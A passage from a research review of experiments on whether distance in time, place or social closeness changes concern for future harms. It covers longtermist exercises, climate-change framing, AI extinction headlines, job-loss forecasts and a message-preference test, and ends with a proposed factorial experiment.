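Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, ran randomized experiments, first without a trade-off and then with one. Participants either read nothing beforehand or did one of two exercises, both of which presented longtermist principles. In one, they imagined that their water bottle had shattered on a forest path just as a child was coming along it. They were asked whether they would pick up the pieces, then read an argument that it makes no difference whether the child would cut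 herself in a week or in a century. In the other, they imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech.

In a sample of 1,582 Americans, both exercises raised the moral standing that participants gave future people by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Concern for family did not fall, and the committee exercise also raised concern for present-day outsiders and marginalized groups (d = 0.21).

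Another 1,588 Americans each divided 100 "moral concern points" among several groups. The table gives the average for each group. The last row is what remained of the 100 points, including any that people gave to non-living things such as rocks.

| Who received the points | Read nothing | Broken glass | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 65.9 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Strangers and people in need | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
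| Animals and plants | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Future generations | 8.8 | 10.7 | 11.2 |

The additional points for future generations came from family and friends. Strangers and people in need, the group most like the victims of a biased benefits system, lost nothing. Law and colleagues repeated the broken-glass exercise with 5,605 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Future generations gained about one point from a base of ten, family and friends lost about two, and strangers again kept their share. The gain was statistically significant in three of the five countries.

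Concern for the future competes with concern for the present when people have a fixed amount to give, but in these experiments participants gave less to the people they were closest to. That is evidence against one version of the distraction hypothesis, but it is limited. Participants answered straight after reading a text that told them what was right, and they gave up nothing of their own by moving points. More people also dropped out of the committee exercise than out of the other groups. In the points experiment, only 26% of those who finished had been in that group, compared with 38% who had read nothing, and those who persevered with the speech may have cared more about future generations to begin with.

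The table also suggests that time matters much less than closeness. With no exercise beforehand, people gave 66 points to family, friends and acquaintances, about 11 to strangers and the needy, and at most 9 to future generations.

### Making climate change feel closer

Climate change is the best-studied real danger of this kind, since campaigners have long assumed that people do little about it because it seems far away. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) argue in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* that this assumption is doubtful. They review 27 opinion polls from around the world, which show that most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. An article from the Australian university UNSW, *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), summarizes the polls. As early as 1997, almost half of US respondents thought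 climate change was already under way.

Distance may still affect which considerations people rely on. For *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) had 80 psychology students in the UK read about the effects of climate change either in the UK or across the world, so the study varied distance in space, not time. Average support for policies to cut emissions was almost identical, at 3.58 out of 5 for the near text and 3.54 for the distant one.

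Among students who read about the UK, the more frightened thought the risks more likely, while scepticism about climate change had no clear link to how likely they thought them. Among those who read about the world, the more sceptical thought the risks less likely, and fear had no clear link. Scepticism was also linked to lower support for adapting to climate change, but only among those who read about the world. Its link to what students would do themselves was equally strong in both groups.

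Brügger and colleagues had predicted this from construal level theory, reasoning that fear is a reaction to the immediate situation and scepticism is an abstract belief. But a check found no sign that the distant text had made students think more abstractly. Students who read about the UK also rated different risks from those who read about the world, which could have distorted the comparison.

They ran a second experiment to test whether fear was the cause. Some participants watched a three-minute video with dramatic music, thunder and dead cattle, while others saw the same dangers with calmer music and milder pictures. The effect of inducing fear did not vary with distance as predicted. The earlier pattern reappeared only for self-reported fear. People who are easily frightened by climate change may differ from others in many ways, so the result doesn't show that a near focus makes fear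 itself more influential.

*Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) reports two meta-analyses. In 40 studies that measured people's views without trying to change them, those who saw climate change as more distant tended to do less about it (r = −0.24, a d of about 0.5). In 34 experiments with 57,855 people, attempts to make climate change seem closer had almost no effect on action (r = 0.03, a d of about 0.06).

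One explanation is confounding. A person who rejects climate science may both call the danger remote and do nothing about it, and a text about local floods won't change the underlying belief. Another is that the texts don't make climate change feel closer. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *"Going the distance"?*, note that such attempts often fail to reduce the perceived distance by much, and *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* reports inconsistent effects from bringing climate change closer in time or socially. In a pilot test by Brügger and colleagues, a text that mentioned the UK more than 20 times did not make climate change feel nearer. The 2026 meta-analyses found larger effects when researchers changed several kinds of distance at once, so stronger methods might work better.

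*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a more personal approach. A language model wrote letters from 2050, either from a stranger or from the reader's own child, using the child's name, age and location. The analysis covers 1,654 American parents, some of whom read a factual report instead. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a study in 63 countries in which writing a letter to a future generation was among the most successful ways to raise support for climate policy, perhaps because writing engages people more than reading does.

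People may prefer to relieve suffering they can see. *Boosting climate motivation with psychological interventions* describes an experiment in which participants who had received no persuasion were more willing to work to provide food than to reduce climate change. This result is consistent with a preference for helping present victims but doesn't demonstrate one, because hunger and climate change differ in many ways besides timing.

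### What carries over to AI

The victims in nearly all these experiments are other people, but many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect to be among its victims. Hubinger, for example, thinks extinction could come within a decade, and someone can worry about that without caring about future generations. *Future Selves, Future Others*, from the John Templeton Foundation, describes how Law and Syropoulos distinguish people's sense of connection to their own future selves from their sense of responsibility to later generations.

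In the 100-point experiment, respondents gave about two thirds of their points to family and friends, who would die if extinction came within ten years. They gave less than a tenth to future generations, who would die if it came in 2200. Strangers and people in need received about a tenth, and victims of biased software are usually strangers to the respondent. On these figures, people would care much more about an imminent catastrophe than about biased software, and would care roughly equally about biased software and a catastrophe in 2200. The date would matter mainly because it determines who dies. This is a rough inference, because the points measure how much people care about each group in general, not about a particular harm.

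These experiments are compatible with the AIMS polls, in which perceived threat rose with distance, because the polls asked where harm was likely. Coleman and DeSteno's participants knew that Mary was in pain and differed only in how much they minded.

None of these experiments asked about the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. Mary suffers in 2047, but they would never suffer, so empathy for pain can't explain concern for them. Coleman and DeSteno suspect that suffering caused by technology nobody has built yet may be especially hard to imagine. If so, empathy would decline more steeply with distance in time for AI harms than for a broken ankle, unless films have already shown people what those harms might look like.

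The climate findings may apply better to AI. If distance affects concern about AI as Brügger and colleagues found it affects concern about climate change, describing a catastrophe as remote would leave average concern about the same but make it depend more on whether people believe the forecast. Attempts to make the danger seem closer might have more effect than they do with climate change, on which many people made up their minds long ago.

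Comparing age groups would help separate fear for oneself from concern for later generations. A researcher could give 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds the same account of an AI disaster and vary only its date, from next year to 2120. If people care mainly about their own survival, the older group's concern should fall sharply once the date passes about 2045, and the younger group's several decades later. If they care about future people for those people's own sake, the two groups should respond to the date similarly. Concern for grandchildren would blur the result, so the researcher would also have to ask participants whether they have any.

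## Experiments that change what people read about AI risk

Some experiments test how reading about AI's dangers affects people by randomly assigning them different texts. In the largest, headlines about extinction made people more inclined to believe in existential risk and did not consistently lower their ratings of present harms. In another, a forecast of mass job loss worried people about equally whether it was dated 2026 or 2060. When a third team had people choose between messages, people chose those about extinction least often. These studies measured belief, worry and persuasion, but not how wrong people thought a harm would be.

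### Headlines about extinction

According to the distraction hypothesis, people who read about extinction will care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this three times in 2024 with participants from Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

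Hoes and Gilardi had each participant read either five news headlines with their opening lines or nothing. One set of headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another covered its immediate effects on society, and a third covered its benefits. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely people thought an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions, which they call capability, likelihood and impact.

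In June, people rated present harms well above existential risk on capability and likelihood, and rated the two about the same on impact. Reading about extinction did not reverse this order.

Oddly, people rated existential risk and present harms as about equally significant. The scale may be part of the reason, because someone who rates misinformation 9 out of 10 can rate the end of humanity only one point higher. The ten-year limit also lowers the likelihood rating of anyone who expects a catastrophe in 2050. Hoes and Gilardi count job losses among the immediate risks, though much of the job loss people fear has not happened yet.

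Gilardi concludes, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. But none of the three questions was about worry. The ratings show that people find present harms more believable.

The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. Hoes and Gilardi report each effect with a P value, the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least that large. The effect and its P value can be used to calculate a rough 95% interval. For example, an effect of 0.11 with P = 0.45 is about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.11 / 0.76 = 0.145. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the effect, from −0.18 to 0.40. Where the reported P value rounds to zero, the table gives the widest interval consistent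 with that rounding.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | P after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: capability | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | Below 0.005 |
| Existential risk: capability | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Existential risk: capability | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | Below 0.005 |
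| Present harms: capability | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

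Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, so most of the evidence is against distraction. The June results also limit how large any distraction could be. Assuming ratings on the ten-point scale had a standard deviation of about 2.5, the lower ends of the intervals for likelihood and impact correspond to a fall of only d = 0.07.

The May result for impact is the exception, and it deserves more attention than the others because it fits the contrast effect that Jecker, Atuire and colleagues proposed. That effect should lower ratings of how much present harms matter without making them seem less likely. In May, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower and their likelihood slightly higher.

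Hoes and Gilardi give this result little weight because its P value after correction, 0.051, just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, so three or four would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The correction reduces such false positives by requiring stronger evidence for each effect, but this also makes it easier to conclude, as Hoes and Gilardi do, that there is no distraction.

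A better reason for doubt is that the result did not recur in June. But the June estimate for impact is about as precise as the May one, so it doesn't override the earlier result. A simple average of the two gives a fall of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.05. The gap between them is also larger than chance would usually produce, which suggests that something differed between the experiments. Half of the May participants were British, and each person in May rated one statement about present harms, while each person in June rated all of them. Comparing the British and American participants in May would show whether nationality mattered.

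Together, the three experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't cause a large distraction effect. They don't rule out a small effect, limited to how important people think present harms are.

### What a few headlines can't show

Single-exposure experiments might understate the effect of years of coverage, since people who read the same warning every week may gradually stop thinking about other problems. They might also overstate it, because participants answered right after reading and the effect may fade within days.

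By February 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already seen warnings about extinction. If the coverage of 2023 had distracted them, it would have done so in every group, and the experiments could detect only the effect of five more headlines. An experiment in 2022, before most people had heard of the danger, would have been a stronger test. Now the best option may be to pay people to read such news regularly for several months, as some studies have done with television and social media.

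The control group read nothing, so the table combines the effect of reading about extinction with the effect of reading about AI at all. People who read about AI's benefits would be a useful comparison, because they also read five headlines in the same style.

Ceiling effects occur when many people already give the highest rating, so their ratings can't rise. Present harms are likely candidates, since some are already certain to happen within ten years. A ceiling would mainly hide increases in concern about present harms, so it could make extinction headlines look less helpful than they are. But it can also hide a decrease. Someone who would have rated bias 12 if the scale went that high could lose two points of concern and still answer 10.

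The ratings also didn't require people to choose between dangers. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in February and May to rank outcomes, and gave some the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their published analysis of distraction focuses on the ratings. The closest forced choice is Law and colleagues' 100-point experiment, in which strangers lost no points to future generations.

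The participants also came from Prolific, whose users see less threat in AI than the general public does. That could matter if people who are more easily alarmed are also more easily distracted, though nobody has shown that they are.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not test for crowding out between institutions, because it would study individuals. Hoes is also more cautious than the paper's title. In the university's release, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

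### Whether one worry about AI feeds another

Some people think the distraction hypothesis is backwards, and that worrying about one AI problem makes people worry more about others. On their view, someone who learns that AI might escape human control has a new reason to distrust the technology, and is unlikely to become more relaxed about its use in hiring.

Reading about extinction risk could raise concern about present harms in at least two ways. It could make AI seem more powerful, since a system that could outwit governments could surely also write convincing disinformation. It could also reduce trust in AI companies, since a reader who decides that they are reckless about extinction may assume that they are also careless about privacy.

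People who read about extinction rated AI's ability to cause present harms 0.18 points higher in February and 0.12 points higher in June, on a five-point scale, which fits the power explanation. But the June increase was not significant after correction, and people can think AI is more capable of spreading misinformation without minding it more. Hou, Hao and colleagues found that people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively after reading about catastrophe, which fits either the power or the trust explanation.

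Hoes and Gilardi tested whether a general fear of AI produced all these answers. They used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to vary together. Existential risk and present harms formed separate groups, so people seem to have distinct opinions about each, although the two could still be related.

Remedies for present harms can also help reduce future risk. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots. A government might respond by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, clear legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that this is far from guaranteed, because a government could instead require only age limits on chatbots.

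Two worries can reinforce each other and still compete for a person's money or vote. A woman who reads about extinction may become more worried about deepfakes and yet move her monthly donation from a privacy group to a safety institute. The argument that the two concerns are complements explains her opinions, but only the forced choice shows where her donation goes. The ratings also come from the general public. People who already campaign for one cause may react to news about the other by defending their own, and no experiment has tested them.

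### The same forecast dated 2026, 2030 or 2060

Headlines about extinction and headlines about bias differ in much more than when the harm would happen. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came much closer to isolating the effect of timing by changing only the year in a forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their paper in *The Journal of Politics*, and its *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the experiment in more detail.

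In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would disappear, rated how worried they were about job loss, and gave their views on several policies.

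Menon and Zhang's main finding is that the nearer dates generally did not raise concern about job loss. They also did not raise support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The three dated texts taken together increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not affect policy views.

UC Merced's longer account reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry. These statements appear to conflict, but both make sense if they compare each dated group with the control group. In that case, all three texts raised worry a little, but only the increase for 2060 was statistically significant. The abstract rules out the more natural reading, that worry generally grew as the date came closer.

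This can happen even if the dates make no real difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose each group had 610 people and, compared with the control group, the 2026 text raised worry by d = 0.09, the 2030 text by 0.10 and the 2060 text by 0.13. In groups of that size, an effect must exceed about 0.11 to be significant, so only the 2060 text has a significant effect. The average of the three, about 0.11, is also significant because it draws on three times as many readers. But the 2060 and 2026 effects differ by only 0.04, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

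The effect of timing therefore has to be judged by comparing the groups that were given dates. According to UC Merced, people who read that the breakthrough was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was distant. With 610 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.16, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

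Several explanations of concern predict much larger differences:

- **Steady discounting at 5% a year.** A job loss in 2060 should count for about a fifth of the same loss in 2026, because 1 / 1.05^34 = 0.19.
- **Personal relevance.** Anyone older than 31 when the experiment took place will be over 67 in 2060, and most US adults were older than that. If people worried only about their own pay, the 2060 forecast should have left most of them unmoved.
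- **Construal level theory.** The more distant date should raise moral concern very slightly, by perhaps d = 0.04 if the effect were similar to the one implied by the multilab replication. An experiment of this size could not detect that.

Worry was not clearly lower with the 2060 text than with the 2026 text, which counts against simple discounting and a narrow version of personal relevance. This result neither supports nor refutes construal level theory, because the theory's moral prediction is about condemning wrongdoers and nobody in the forecast does anything wrong. If the 2060 text did raise worry detectably more than the 2026 text, the difference would be several times larger than the theory's effect on abstraction could plausibly explain.

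Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found forecasts for 2060 more believable than claims of imminent disruption. This is reasonable, because it is hard to believe that AI might replace teachers and nurses within three years. If they are right, the experiment changed both the date and how likely readers thought the forecast was. The nearer forecast's lower credibility might have cancelled out the extra worry that a nearer danger would otherwise cause.

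Some evidence counts against the suggestion. According to the Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, the median US adult in 2023 expected human-level AI in only five years. That would make 2030 the most believable of the three dates, yet the 2030 text did not significantly raise worry. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because a person can expect human-level AI by 2028 and still doubt that hospitals will replace their nurses soon afterwards. Menon and Zhang note that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

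The texts also had little effect on when people expected jobs to disappear. Participants moved their estimates somewhat earlier after reading about AI's rapid development, but UC Merced describes the overall change as not meaningful, and Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn". If people who read "2026" and people who read "2060" ended up with expectations only three years apart, the later date would cause someone who discounts at 5% a year about 14% less worry, compared with 81% less for the full 34-year gap. The experiment may therefore measure people's reluctance to revise their forecasts more than the effect of time.

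Menon and Zhang's result might be different today. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. People who take that possibility seriously should find a near date easier to believe than people did in March 2024. If Menon and Zhang are right about credibility, repeating their experiment with the dates 2028 and 2062 should now produce more worry about the nearer date.

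The lack of effect on policy views is less surprising. Zhang found in three earlier experiments, summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), that making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Attempts to make climate change feel closer have had similarly little effect on what people do. In both cases, people may accept that a danger is close but doubt that the proposed policy would help.

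### Choosing between messages

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages, which ratings don't do. The 1,063 respondents chose the messages that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages as similar in length as possible and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

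Their method, maximum difference scaling, gets a lot of information from few questions. When a person picks the most and least compelling of four messages, those two choices reveal five of the six possible comparisons, because the top choice ranks above the other three and the remaining two rank above the bottom choice. Each person answered 15 questions, so every message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

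Weapons of mass destruction came third, behind jobs and children, and had modest scores. The other three themes were more likely to lose than to win, and existential risk came last.

The weapons message's score also suggests that timing doesn't explain the ranking, because the fear that AI will help someone build a weapon is mostly about the future. It is evidence, too, against the idea that people avoid thinking about death, since a message about weapons that could kill millions did better than one about inequality.

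Vividness is not a much better explanation. One of the mental health messages was a short story in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had left them unsure of what was real. It was so unpopular that it lowered the average for the mental health theme from about zero. For jobs and children, Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements of risk worked better than emotional stories or appeals to what other people think.

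They explain the ranking by personal relevance. That fits the success of messages about jobs, but people aged 65 and over with adult children, many of whom no longer have a job to lose, were among the most responsive to the messages about jobs and children. People without children ranked the messages about children second. Concern for family, or for other people's children, explains these results better than self-interest. But extinction would kill everyone's children, so relevance alone can't explain why it came last. Respondents presumably also doubted that extinction would happen, or that a petition would prevent it, but the test did not measure either doubt.

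Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when they claim that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. It was the weakest or second weakest in most groups, but ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Younger people may find the scenario more believable or expect to be alive when it happens.

The test measures which of 18 messages people prefer, so a theme can come last and still persuade many people. It had no control group, and respondents only predicted what would move them to act. Each theme had three messages, so one badly written message can change the ranking of themes, as the story about the therapist nearly did. Another writer might have produced a better message about extinction.

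Trippenbach and colleagues, who include staff of the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want campaigns to talk about jobs and children, so they have a stake in the result. But they say that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act, so they also had reasons to want those warnings to work.

The test is weak evidence about moral concern, because someone may think that risking human extinction is the worst wrong and still find a message about it unconvincing if it gives them nothing to do. It does help in assessing the critics' complaint about distraction, because people who were forced to choose did not abandon concrete harms for extinction.

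### Changing date, size and probability separately

No published experiment on AI appears to have varied a harm's date, size and probability separately. Menon and Zhang varied the date, but readers may have assumed that the probability changed with it. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines varied all three together.

Research on pensions shows why the probability matters. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews asked a national sample of Americans about a proposed reform of Social Security, the US public pension system, and varied when its benefits would arrive. Support fell as the benefits moved further into the future, mainly because of uncertainty, especially doubts about whether the government would use the money wisely. A preference for having things sooner mattered much less. People who seem to care less about future benefits may instead doubt that the benefits will arrive as promised.

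The same could happen with AI, in either direction. A reader may think the decades before 2060 leave enough time to prevent a disaster, or enough time for AI to become capable of causing one.

Surveys are also limited because everything in them is hypothetical. *Think Ahead* (2018), a paper on foreign policy opinions, argues from construal level theory that people who imagine a war in a questionnaire think about it more abstractly than people who face one, and so give less thought to its costs. If this also applies to AI, even a text about a risk expected next year may feel remote. The experiments would then underestimate how much it matters to people in real life whether a risk is near or far.

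A better experiment would use a harm that readers can believe at any date, such as a fault in an AI system that controls part of a power grid. Researchers could randomly vary three facts about it:

| Fact | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2028 | 2062 |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Probability | 1% | 10% |

This gives eight versions of the text, and each participant would read one. Because every participant helps to estimate the effect of all three facts, about 3,200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1 for each fact. Detecting the effect of d = 0.04 that construal level theory might predict for the date would take nearly 20,000 people.

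Two of the combinations, a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, have the same expected harm of 100 deaths. Someone who follows expected harm would be equally concerned about both, while someone who dreads catastrophes would be more concerned about the 10,000 deaths. Someone who treats improbable events as distant, as construal level theory suggests, would also judge the less likely disaster more harshly. To tell whether dread or distance explains the response, the researchers could compare texts with equal deaths and different probabilities, which the eight versions already include.

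Participants should say how wrong it would be for the company to run the system without fixing the fault and, separately, how worried they are for themselves. If they also estimate the probability themselves, researchers can see whether the date still matters among people who accepted the figure they read.
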